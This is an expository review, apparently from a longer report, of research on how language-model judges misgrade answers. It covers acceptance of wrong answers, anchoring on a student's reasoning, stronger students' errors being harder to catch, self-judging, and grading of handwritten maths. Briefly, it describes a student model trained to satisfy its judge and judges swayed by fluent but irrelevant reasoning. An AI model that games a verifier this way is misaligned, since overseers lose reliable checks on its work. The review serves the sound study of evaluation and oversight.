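The reasoning made right and wrong answers harder for most judges to tell apart. The sum of accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong answers fell for nine of the ten judges, including Claude, and rose only for DeepSeek-V3.1. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can make good use of the reasoning, and Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so becoming stricter would also have raised it.

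On GSM8K, showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning increased the number of wrong answers it accepted from 12 to 26 out of 30. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it also accepted more of the right answers, which made up 94% of the total.

Tu and colleagues also kept the answer the same and added four true but irrelevant sentences to the reasoning, about things like how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. When these sentences came at the start, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. When they came at the end, Qwen3-8B's rate fell by only five points. These results show that judges respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads, even when this has nothing to do with the answer. The rates cover right and wrong answers together, so the drops aren't evidence that the judges got better at catching errors.

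The judges in these experiments had to give a verdict straight away, and might have been less swayed by the student's reasoning if they had written out their own first.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested two ways of making a judge solve the problem itself. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers to GSM8K problems when the prompt told it to recompute the answer with the student's answer in view. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first and whether that answer matched the student's determined the verdict.

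Zhou also derives a limit on how much of this inability can explain. A judge that solves independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only if it gets the question wrong itself. Therefore

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − the judge's solving accuracy on the same questions

Inability can explain at most about 7 points of the judge's 71.9% acceptance rate for wrong answers, not the other 65. The rate is unusually high because the wrong answers came from a model that Zhou had trained to satisfy the judge. But even before that training, the judge accepted about 65% of the model's wrong answers when given an ordinary judging prompt.

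Zhou calls the excess "anchoring" and calculates that at least 1.2 bits of information leaked from the student's answer into the judge's. This estimate holds only if the judge solved the problem and compared the answers, as the prompt told it to. A judge that said "correct" without solving the problem would also exceed the limit. The matching rule also means the judge no longer decides the verdict, so it would remove a tendency to say "correct" as well as any effect of the student's answer.

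Solving the problem first can't help a judge that makes the same mistake as the student. In Gozel's experiment, it eliminated the highly scored wrong programs on the interval task, where the judge's own solution happened to be right. On a second task, which the judge couldn't solve, the counts of such programs rose from 37 to 50 and from 41 to 75, each out of 96.

According to Zhou, judges from different families accept the same errors because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, when 497 would be expected if their verdicts were independent. The difference is real but fairly small, and it could also arise because some errors are harder to spot than others. Most of the unanimous acceptances occurred because each judge accepted so many wrong answers. The 14 judges of programming feedback in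 *Beyond Consensus* provide better evidence of a shared weakness, since they agreed on their false acceptances far more often than would be expected by chance.

Judges sometimes mention the decisive information in their explanations but fail to apply it. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) describes a problem in which Sara earns money for mowing a lawn only after the first four times. The judge quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

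*C2-Faith* (2026) found that o4-mini missed errors more often in steps full of procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", and caught them more often in steps with concrete mathematical expressions. This fits a judge that checks what it can calculate and otherwise goes by whether the text sounds right. The paper also found that when o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered step, it tended to use phrases like "directly follows", but this proves little because any model that accepts a step will write something similar.

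### The judge leans towards "correct" when unsure

Such a bias toward acceptance would make a judge accept answers when it is uncertain, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. If the bias exists, researchers should be able to strengthen or weaken it without changing the judge's knowledge.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* did this by varying the four worked examples in a judge's prompt. Llama-3.1-8B compared short answers to questions about videos with a reference answer. Since it had the right answer and no long argument to follow, the first two causes should matter little. The researchers used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout, and took the agreed verdict of two people as the gold label, with another model settling disagreements. The published error counts give these rates:

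| Examples with the verdict "yes" | NExT-QA: right answers accepted | NExT-QA: wrong answers rejected | MSVD-QA: right answers accepted | MSVD-QA: wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 73% | 62% | 76% | 58% |
| 2 of 4, set A | 63% | 54% | 69% | 52% |
| 2 of 4, set B | 68% | 62% | 79% | 56% |
| 3 of 4 | 94% | 24% | 90% | 29% |

With three "yes" examples, the jump above the human consensus was 29.5 points on NExT-QA and 19.5 points on MSVD-QA. Three "no" examples had little effect on either dataset. The sum of the two accuracies was almost the same with three "yes" examples as with set A, so the "yes" examples made the judge more lenient than set A did, without making it much better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

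The researchers explain the asymmetry by saying that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so examples marked "yes" add to the lean, while examples marked "no" first have to overcome it. But their results don't show this lean. With balanced examples, the judge's acceptance rate was between 2 points below the human consensus and 2.5 points above it. The researchers didn't record the probabilities the judge gave to "yes" and "no", which would have tested their explanation directly.

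The evidence for the asymmetry is also thin. The study used one judge and only one set of examples skewed in each direction, and the set with three "yes" examples also had a different mix of question types. The choice of examples can matter a great deal, whatever their labels. With a single example in the prompt, measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which example the researchers drew, although in that test the example could also affect the answers being judged.

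The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can create a strong lean towards acceptance, but not that judges have one by default. The fake trivia answers in *Judging the Judges* are better evidence of a default lean. Llama-2 70B often accepted "Yes" and "Sure", which contain no reasoning to follow and aren't mistakes a model would make when answering a trivia question. The paper's high P+ values also fit a lean, but the leniency model treats every surplus of false acceptances as biased guessing.

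### Solving and checking happen in different layers

Sun and colleagues found that models misjudge answers to problems they can solve. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked inside four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, to see what happens to that knowledge during judging. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below, and these four models have 28 or 32 layers.

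The test problems were sums of two single-digit numbers. A flawless solution reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model completes a sentence saying whether the solution is valid. The researchers put a wrong number in the sum only, in the final answer only, or in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". A model scored a point only if it called the faulty version invalid and the flawless one valid:

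| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

When the error was only in the final answer, scores were within about 1.5 points of those in the middle column. Random guessing would score 25%, so three of the four models did worse than guessing when the error was consistent. Yet all four always got the sum right when completing "5 + 8 =" themselves.

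Bertolazzi and colleagues then traced the cause in four steps.

1. They estimated how much each connection in the network affected the verdict. A tiny fraction of the connections, less than 0.1%, was enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. Most of these were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer.
2. Some of the components there, which they call "consistency heads", compare the digits of the two numbers. They respond in the same way to 13 and 13 as to 16 and 16, because in both cases the numbers match.
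3. To test whether these heads control the verdict, the researchers ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on a solution with 16 in both places. They replaced the activity of six heads with an amplified copy of their activity on a solution where the numbers didn't match. The model now detected far more of the errors. Replacing six randomly chosen heads didn't have this effect.
4. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct sum from the activity in each layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this worked only in the higher layers, above those that compare the numbers.

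The model checks that 16 equals 16 before it has worked out that the sum is 13. To confirm this, the researchers copied the activity from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the sum is available, into layer 1. Accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 points. Phi-3-Mini, the only model in which the sum was appreciably readable in the middle layers, was also the best at catching consistent errors without this intervention, but four models are too few to support a strong conclusion.

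The evidence is unusually direct because changing the suspected mechanism changed the verdicts. But it covers only small models, single-digit addition and verdicts given without written working. A judge that writes "5 + 8 = 13" before its verdict puts the result into the text, where the lower layers can use it, so it shouldn't face the same obstacle. Larger models may also compute such sums in earlier layers.

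Similar interventions haven't worked on longer reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found signals inside models that predict whether their reasoning contains an error, but four kinds of intervention failed to use them. The signals may accompany errors without affecting the model's answer. Copying a known sum between layers is also much simpler than getting a model to act on a vague sign of an error.

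### If one error is enough, why isn't rejection easier?

A judge that checks nothing, and so finds no errors, will accept every right answer. To reject a wrong answer, it has to find an error or object without a reason. One error is enough to justify rejecting a solution, while accepting it is justified only if every step holds. That doesn't necessarily make wrong answers easier to judge accurately, because the two accuracies count verdicts whether or not they are justified.

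Suppose that a ten-step solution contains one wrong step, which the judge notices half of the time, and that the judge also objects to 1% of sound steps. If its verdicts on the steps are independent, then

right-answer accuracy = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

wrong-answer accuracy = 1 − 0.5 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 54%

If the judge objects to 5% of sound steps, the two figures become 60% and 68%. The gap reverses even though the judge is no better at noticing the real error. The asymmetry in the logic can therefore produce a gap in either direction, depending on how readily the judge objects.

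Errors are hard to notice because the judge doesn't know where they are or what kind to look for. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* therefore has one model propose specific errors and another model, the judge, check whether each is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The judge's task is narrower because it no longer has to search for errors.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that a judge's ability to detect omissions in a chain of reasoning depended heavily on the prompt. When asked generally to look for errors, the judge found 31% of the omissions. Listing the possible types of error raised this by 48 points without causing more false alarms. When asked specifically about omissions, the judge found 90%, but it also objected to half of the flawless chains, up from a fifth. Contradictions and invented facts, which unlike omissions are visible in the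 text, were easier to detect, and the judge found over 75% of them under every prompt.

Judges help most when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Lu and colleagues found that judges were more useful for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school maths than for factual questions. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, but checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

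Pandit and colleagues provide only weak evidence that checking solutions is easier than writing them even in advanced maths. They had three models check their own solutions, and the share of steps each model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. But a model that approved all of its own steps would get the same score on both measures, so the higher judging scores show only that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

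### Which causes can the evidence separate?

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it cannot solve the question itself. This cause is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can ask the judge to solve the same questions. It explains at most 7 points of the 71.9% in Zhou's experiment, but it seems to be the main problem in Gozel's interval task. Its contribution depends on the judge and the task together, so no single figure could apply to judges in general.

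Hiding the student's reasoning from a judge shows how much that reasoning influences the verdict, because the judge's ability and any fixed lean towards "correct" stay the same. It doesn't explain why the judges in Tu and colleagues' study still accepted so many wrong answers when the reasoning was hidden. They may have lacked the knowledge to spot the errors, leaned towards "correct", or been misled by plausible answers.

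A tendency to accept by default is the hardest cause to identify. When a judge finds nothing wrong with a flawed solution and accepts it, the solution's reasoning may have persuaded it, or it may accept whenever it has no objection. The verdict is the same in both cases. Having the judge answer the question itself first removes both possibilities at once, so it doesn't show which one was responsible.

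The separate-circuits explanation may be compatible with the idea that models follow the student's reasoning. A check that only compares the student's numbers with each other will pass any internally consistent solution, so the consistency heads could be one way a model follows that reasoning.

A better test would use one set of wrong answers to questions that the judge has solved several times in a row, and show each answer with and without the reasoning behind it. It would ask half the time whether the answer is right and half the time whether it is wrong, because a judge that merely tends to say "yes" would then contradict itself. None of the experiments above combines these three features.

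## Does it matter how strong the student is and how hard the question is?

Both matter. Judges reject more right answers when the question is harder, and accept more wrong answers when the student is stronger. The main evidence is *Variation in Verification*, a September 2025 study in which Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge each other's answers.

### Fifteen models judging each other

The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each served as both student and judge. The 12 benchmarks contain 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language.

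Each student answered every question 64 times. A student's pass rate on a question is the share of its answers that were right, and the average pass rate over all the students defines how hard the question is. A question with an average of 10% is hard, and one with 90% is easy. Zhou and colleagues then drew eight answers from each set of 64, four right and four wrong if the student had produced enough of both. Judges saw the question and the student's solution but no reference answer, and explained their reasoning before giving a verdict.

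Weak students fail easy questions that strong students never miss, so comparing wrong-answer accuracy across all their errors would also mean comparing different questions. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only questions that every student had got wrong at least once, and used one wrong answer from each student per question.

### Hard questions and false rejections

Zhou and colleagues split the questions into four equal groups by difficulty. Accuracy on right answers rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, but accuracy on wrong answers showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi, citing this study, report that one judge rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest.

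A proposed explanation is that judges often solve the question themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags match again if Bob picks one of the two balls that share a colour from the six in his bag, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right, but GPT-4o, as the judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

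To check how common this is, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini examine GPT-4o's explanations for 5,000 right answers at each level of difficulty. On hard questions, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. Such mistakes are an important cause, but the other 61% or so need another explanation.

Some questions may also count as hard because the gold label is debatable. One question has the premise that platypuses are mammals and asks whether we can infer that they are reptiles. The correct answer is listed as "uncertain", presumably because no premise rules out a mammal being a reptile, and only 12% of the students' answers matched it. Qwen2.5-72B rejected a student's "uncertain" and gave "no" as the correct answer. This counts as a false rejection in the study, but many people would agree with the judge.

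Failing to solve a question does much less harm to wrong-answer accuracy, because the judge still rejects any wrong answer that differs from its own. An appendix uses this to explain why balanced accuracy fell below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions. Suppose a judge always picks a wrong option and accepts only answers that match its own. It then rejects every right answer. If there are k options, and judge and student choose independently among the k − 1 wrong ones, then

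wrong-answer accuracy = (k − 2) / (k − 1)

With three options this is 50%, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. With ten options it is 89%, for a balanced accuracy of 44%, and with open-ended answers balanced accuracy approaches 50%. (The appendix says that the correct rejections occur when judge and student pick the same wrong option, but they occur when the two pick different ones.)

### Stronger students make errors that are harder to catch

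On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. In all three domains, nearly all the judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the student was stronger. Their accuracy on right answers was mostly above 70% for every student and rose a little for the stronger ones.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the cause with two wrong solutions to one problem. Paul and Jesse each choose a random number from the first six primes, and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. The sum is even if both choose 2 or both choose an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then included the odd sums as well and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o left out the case where both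 choose 2 and reached 25/36 by an otherwise consistent argument. Qwen2.5-72B repeated this error and accepted the answer, although it had solved the same problem correctly when judging Llama's solution.

GPT-4.1-mini then searched 98,782 wrong answers for three surface-level errors: self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. Stronger students made these errors in a smaller share of their wrong answers. This fits the explanation, but the students also differ in many other ways. A more direct test would take wrong answers from a single student and compare how often judges reject those with surface errors and those without.

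Mislabelled answers could also produce a decline, because more of a strong student's "wrong" answers are really right. Keeping only questions that every student failed at least once may make this worse, since even the best student "fails" a question with a faulty key. But noise can't plausibly account for the whole drop. If Qwen2.5-72B rejects 68% of truly wrong answers and accepts 95% of right ones (an assumed figure), the earlier formula for label noise requires that

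e = (0.68 − 0.17) / (0.68 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 81%

of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" answers were right. Zhou and colleagues had other programs and two language models recheck answers that their main program marked wrong, so the true share should be far lower.

Qwen2.5-72B is from the same model family as Qwen3-32B, but Llama-3.1-8B is not. Some of the 51-point drop may therefore occur because judges are more likely to accept wrong answers from models in their own family. Judges from other families also show the decline, so shared family can't be the only cause.

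The pattern also held for the much larger Qwen3-235B, and for Qwen2.5-72B under two other prompts, one of which told it to solve the problem before judging. Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, where the model writes out long reasoning before its verdict. These judges too caught fewer errors from stronger students, although the decline looks smaller in the colour-coded results. The one clear difference was that their wrong-answer accuracy improved as questions got easier, which hadn't happened with the ordinary models.

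### Does a better solver make a better judge?

Averaged over all questions, a judge's balanced accuracy rose with its own pass rate. The relationship depended on difficulty, as these approximate figures for maths show:

| Average pass rate of the questions | Judge | Questions the judge solves | Balanced accuracy as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 70% |
| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 70% |
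| 40–50% (medium) | another model | 50% | 70% |
| 40–50% (medium) | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 75% |

On medium questions, judging performance rose almost linearly with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9, but the gains were small. In the table, models that solved 30 points more judged only about five points better. On hard questions, better solvers were barely better judges, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to even the best judges solving no more than about 60% of the questions. On the easiest questions, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything but differed by about ten points as judges, possibly because one is better at spotting subtle errors.

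Results for newer judges suggest that stronger models do better mainly because they accept fewer wrong answers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on proofs for Olympiad-level problems. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often on average, while the two groups' false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

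These findings may not conflict with the flat line on hard questions, because Zhou and colleagues define difficulty by the pass rates of their own 15 models. A problem that was hard for those models may be only moderately hard for GPT-5.2, and solving ability would then matter again.

### Stronger students in later tests

*Hard2Verify* provides a small replication. Pandit and colleagues had its three students, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, judge their own and each other's solutions step by step. All three caught the errors of Claude, the weakest student, most easily. GPT-5 wrote the most solutions that were fully correct, but Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, so a stronger student's errors aren't always harder to catch.

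Steps that build on a mistake also count as wrong, so a student that makes an early mistake contributes many wrong steps. A judge that identifies the first one can easily reject the rest. This may make Claude's errors look easier to detect than they are.

*SLMJury* seems to show a related effect. Laddha and colleagues report that the best small judges were accurate on both a strong and a weak student, while weaker judges had larger gaps between the two. They take a gap as a sign that a judge isn't robust to different styles and qualities of solution. But the two students also differed in how often they were wrong (about 22% and 42%). For a judge whose right-answer accuracy R and wrong-answer accuracy W are the same for both students,

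difference in overall accuracy = (0.42 − 0.22) × (R − W)

A judge that accepts everything would score 20 points higher on the strong student, even though it treats both students the same. Leniency alone could therefore explain the gaps.

### Judging one's own answers

When a model judges its own work, the student is exactly as strong as the judge and may share its misconceptions. Lu and colleagues compared how 37 models judged their own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from other families. Better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their family. Training for reasoning improved the Qwen3 models' solving accuracy by 35.4 points on average, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers. They became better at judging answers from other families.

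One likely reason is that these models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors left in a finished answer are then ones that those checks missed.

A simpler explanation, though, is that when models check their own answers, a stronger judge is also a stronger student, and stronger students' errors are harder for anyone to catch. Separating the effect of the judge's strength from that of the student's requires several judges to assess the same wrong answers.

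In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The analysis controlled for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each student's errors were. For all six models, the odds of accepting an error were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the error was their own. If a judge would accept an error from another model 50% of the time, it would accept the same error from itself 70% to 90% of the time.

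Shared misconceptions probably explain much of this. When Jin and colleagues asked the models to answer the questions again without seeing their first answer, the models repeated 79.0% of their wrong answers in the same or a compatible form. Over five rounds of revising their answers using their own verdicts, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. However, these are small models working on images, and they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers to begin with.

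*Hard2Verify* hints at the same weakness in larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching its own errors, but GPT-5 was also worst at catching Gemini's, so those errors may just be hard to catch. Gemini also accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps, compared with 85.1% of GPT-5's correct steps.

A model may also overlook an error because of where it appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle errors in their own output and errors that the prompt presents as someone else's. It reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors in the model's own output, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a word that signals a correction, such as "but" or "however", made models more likely to fix the error. This problem should largely disappear when the judge sees the answer in a fresh prompt, as in the experiments by Lu and by Jin, but shared misconceptions remain.

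### How much does a different family help?

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested newer models on 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. When Claude reviewed its own work in a fresh session, its F1 score, which rewards finding errors and penalizes false alarms, didn't differ significantly from GPT-5.4's. One review by each model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

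The experiment can't show whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes, because the errors were planted. The study is also small and has one author, who excluded one set of Claude's reviews after failing to confirm that they were unedited model output.

Evidence from proofs gives less support to the idea that judges favour students from their own model family. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score university-level proofs by five students, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They report in an appendix that same-family preference was negligible after controls, though scores averaged over right and wrong proofs could still hide a preference that affects only the wrong ones. The benchmark also shows that a judge can be very lenient towards students from other families. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs, though none of the students was a Llama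 model, while human experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every valid proof, it must also have passed 22.5 of the 32.3 flawed proofs in every hundred, or about 70% of them.

Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different providers. A judge from another family is still a sensible choice, but it may share more of a strong student's errors than you would expect.

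### One figure for each judge and student

Wrong-answer accuracy depends on the student as well as the judge. A figure measured only on weak students' errors will usually be too high for a strong student. If a weak student gets 500 of 1,000 problems wrong and a strong one gets 150 wrong, a judge with Qwen2.5-72B's two rates would accept 160 of the weak student's errors and about 125 of the strong student's. The strong student makes 70% fewer errors, but the judge accepts only 22% fewer.

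The same thing can happen when one student improves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that a student which learns from a judge's corrections will mostly keep the errors that the judge misses. For example, a student might be wrong 20% of the time, and the judge might catch 60% of those errors. If the student learned to avoid every error that the judge catches, it would be wrong 8% of the time, and the judge's wrong-answer accuracy would fall to zero even though the judge hadn't changed.

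Researchers have tested this dependence much less on 2026 models. Song's experiment uses recent models but only one student. The comparison of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller judges combines results across students. The students in *QEDBENCH* date from 2025. None of these studies repeats the 15-by-15 comparison with newer models, so the size of the drop for today's strongest students is unknown.

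## What happens when the student is a person?

A language model's solution is typed, goes through its steps in order and usually ends with an answer that a program can find. Pupils write by hand, skip steps, cross things out and may make several mistakes in one solution. They can also reach a right answer through a misconception. Because the judge has to read the handwriting before assessing the work, it is usually a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

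### Misreading wrong work

DrawEduMath is a set of 2,030 images from an American online learning platform. Each image shows a school maths problem next to one pupil's handwritten or drawn response, and comes with questions whose answers are based on teachers' notes. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the set to test 11 vision-language models released in 2025. About 79% of the questions ask about the content of the response, such as how many squares the pupil drew, and 8.5% ask whether the work is right or what is wrong with it.

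A model can fail on wrong work in two ways: misdescription and false acceptance. In one example of misdescription, a pupil drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, and a model reported nine, the number in a correct solution. A false acceptance would be counting the 12 squares properly and still calling the drawing correct. Misdescription can also lead to false acceptance, because a model that miscounts the squares as nine may find no error in the drawing.

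All 11 models described wrong work less accurately than correct work. Pupils might simply make more errors on problems whose drawings are hard to read, so Lucy and colleagues fitted a regression that compares responses to the same problem:

accuracy on response i to problem j = β₀ + β₁ × sᵢⱼ + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here s is 1 if the response has no errors and 0 otherwise, u adjusts for the problem, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much better the model describes correct work than work with errors. It ranged from 0.0585 for GPT-5 to 0.1013 for Llama 4 Scout, or roughly 6 to 10 percentage points.

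Untidy images don't explain the gap either. The lead author redrew 336 responses neatly on a digital canvas, and the four models tested on them still did 4 to 10 points worse on wrong work. A more likely explanation is that models fill in what a correct solution would contain. Of these models' mistakes about wrong work, 29% to 35% matched what most pupils with correct solutions had done. Some of those matches could be coincidence, and the analysis includes no estimate of how many to expect by chance.

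Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, do provide such an estimate. They assembled false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from people's recorded pen strokes and asked models to transcribe them. If a model writes 333, the correct product, it has "repaired" the equation. Any model misreads some digits, so they calculated how many repairs each model's ordinary misreadings alone would produce. Nine of ten open models made 6.6 to 19.5 times that number. Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 repairs in 900 readings, compared with an expected 1.6.

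The models could often read the digits they changed. When asked for a single digit, they mostly reported it as written, but they changed the same digit when transcribing the whole equation. They also copied typed versions of the false equations almost perfectly.

A system that transcribes the page and then grades the transcript can't catch an error that was repaired during transcription, because the transcript contains a correct equation. On these clean images, the open models repaired 0.9% to 8.0% of false equations. If a fifth of pupils' answers were wrong, that would mean 2 to 16 wrong answers marked correct per 1,000 answers. On photographs of handwritten solutions with one wrong number, the same models wrote the correct number instead in 7% to 32% of readings. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama couldn't estimate how many of these corrections to expect from ordinary misreading, and neither set of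 images uses pupils' natural mistakes.

A model can also misread a student's work and still grade it correctly. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' transcriptions of university students' circuit homework with expert-corrected transcriptions. Many errors did not affect a right-or-wrong grade because they were in parts of the solution that the marking scheme ignored. The errors harmed grading more when the grader had to deduct marks for specific mistakes.

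### Failing to call wrong work wrong

Questions about correctness and errors were the hardest kind in DrawEduMath, as they had been for older models. Misreading the student's response is only part of the problem, because models given a teacher's description of the response scored higher on these questions, but still lower than they did on other questions without a description.

About half of these are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pupil put the decimal point in the right place. Some models scored close to 50% on them. The pupil had done the thing in question correctly about 59% of the time, so a model that approved everything would have scored about 59%. Some models reported errors that weren't there while others overlooked real ones, and models from the same developer could differ in which they did.

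Most of the remaining questions are about what errors the student made. For correct work, the model only has to answer that there are none, but for wrong work it has to describe the error, so its scores on correct and wrong work aren't directly comparable.

A clearer measurement comes from Henkel, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing the Big Picture*, who had four models grade 288 handwritten answers to arithmetic problems by middle-school pupils in Ghana. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

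| Judge | Right answers accepted (of 147) | Wrong answers rejected (of 141) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 (97%) | 130 (92%) | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 | 142 (97%) | 100 (71%) | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 121 (82%) | 106 (75%) | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 | 142 (97%) | 81 (57%) | 77% |

GPT-4.1 rejected 26 right answers, while the other models rejected four or five each. It also accepted 35 wrong answers, so it was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both right and wrong answers, rather than just stricter.

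The paper's text contradicts its table, and the table above follows the text. The headings for the two kinds of mistake appear to be swapped in the paper's table, because otherwise the number of right answers would differ between judges. The paper also says that 51% of answers were wrong, but the counts fit 51% being right. If 51% were in fact wrong and the text is mistaken, the two middle columns in the table above should be swapped, and the Claude models would be harsh rather than lenient.

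GPT-4.1 rejected one pupil's correct answer to a problem about a pipe. A workman cuts off a fifth of the pipe, the piece is 3 metres long, and the pupil has to find the original length. The pupil multiplied 1/5 by 3, got 3/5, and then somehow wrote the correct answer, 15. The prompt asked only whether the answer was correct, so this counts as a false rejection, though a teacher might still want to know about the working.

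Judges can also be lenient when they award marks out of a total. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash overmarked students' analysis papers by an average of 4.85 marks out of 50. The excess was most visible in papers that deserved between 10 and 30 marks. On geometry, it was too harsh by a negligible 0.28 marks. Gemini 3.8 Flash made smaller errors on every exam, and its error in analysis was less than half as large.

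*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports almost no grading error on perfect handwritten solutions and much larger errors on imperfect ones. Deciding how many marks a flawed solution deserves is harder than giving full marks to a perfect one, so the larger errors don't necessarily show leniency.

Other results are more favourable. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) found no consistent leniency or strictness in any model or on any question, and most disagreements with human graders came from misreading. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, compared models with examiners on 32,534 responses to mock versions of the exams that British pupils take at 16. Two examiners had marked each response independently. In maths, where 44% of responses included handwriting, the best model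 agreed with the examiners at a weighted kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.84 between the two examiners.

The models in that study had the official-style mark scheme, so their task was closer to judging with a reference answer. The authors also work for Medly AI, which wrote the mock exams. Like any kappa, the 0.86 doesn't separate marks that are too generous from marks that are too harsh.

### One planted error in a typed solution

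Newer models do very well when the work is easy to read. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars found in bridges and roofs. The "student" was a program that wrote out a solution as an engineering undergraduate might and inserted one mistake. Each model received the problem, the solution, diagrams of the forces and the question "Is my work correct?" It scored a point only if it rejected the work and named the first wrong step.

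In one setting, the program reversed signs in the first step, so the mistake carried through to every later result. In the other, it calculated the forces in the bars correctly but labelled stretched bars as compressed and compressed bars as stretched. The judges' failures divide as follows:

| | Reversed signs | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions per judge | 163 | 52 |
| Responses from all 13 judges | 2,119 | 676 |
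| Mean score | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| Called the work correct | 27 | 3 |
| Rejected it but named the wrong step | 24 | 26 |
| Gave no usable response | 4 | 0 |

The judges therefore accepted 1.3% of the wrong solutions in the first setting and 0.4% in the second. Even judges that often failed to solve the problems could find the errors. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, solved 64.5% of all 200 benchmark problems but scored 91.4% on reversed signs.

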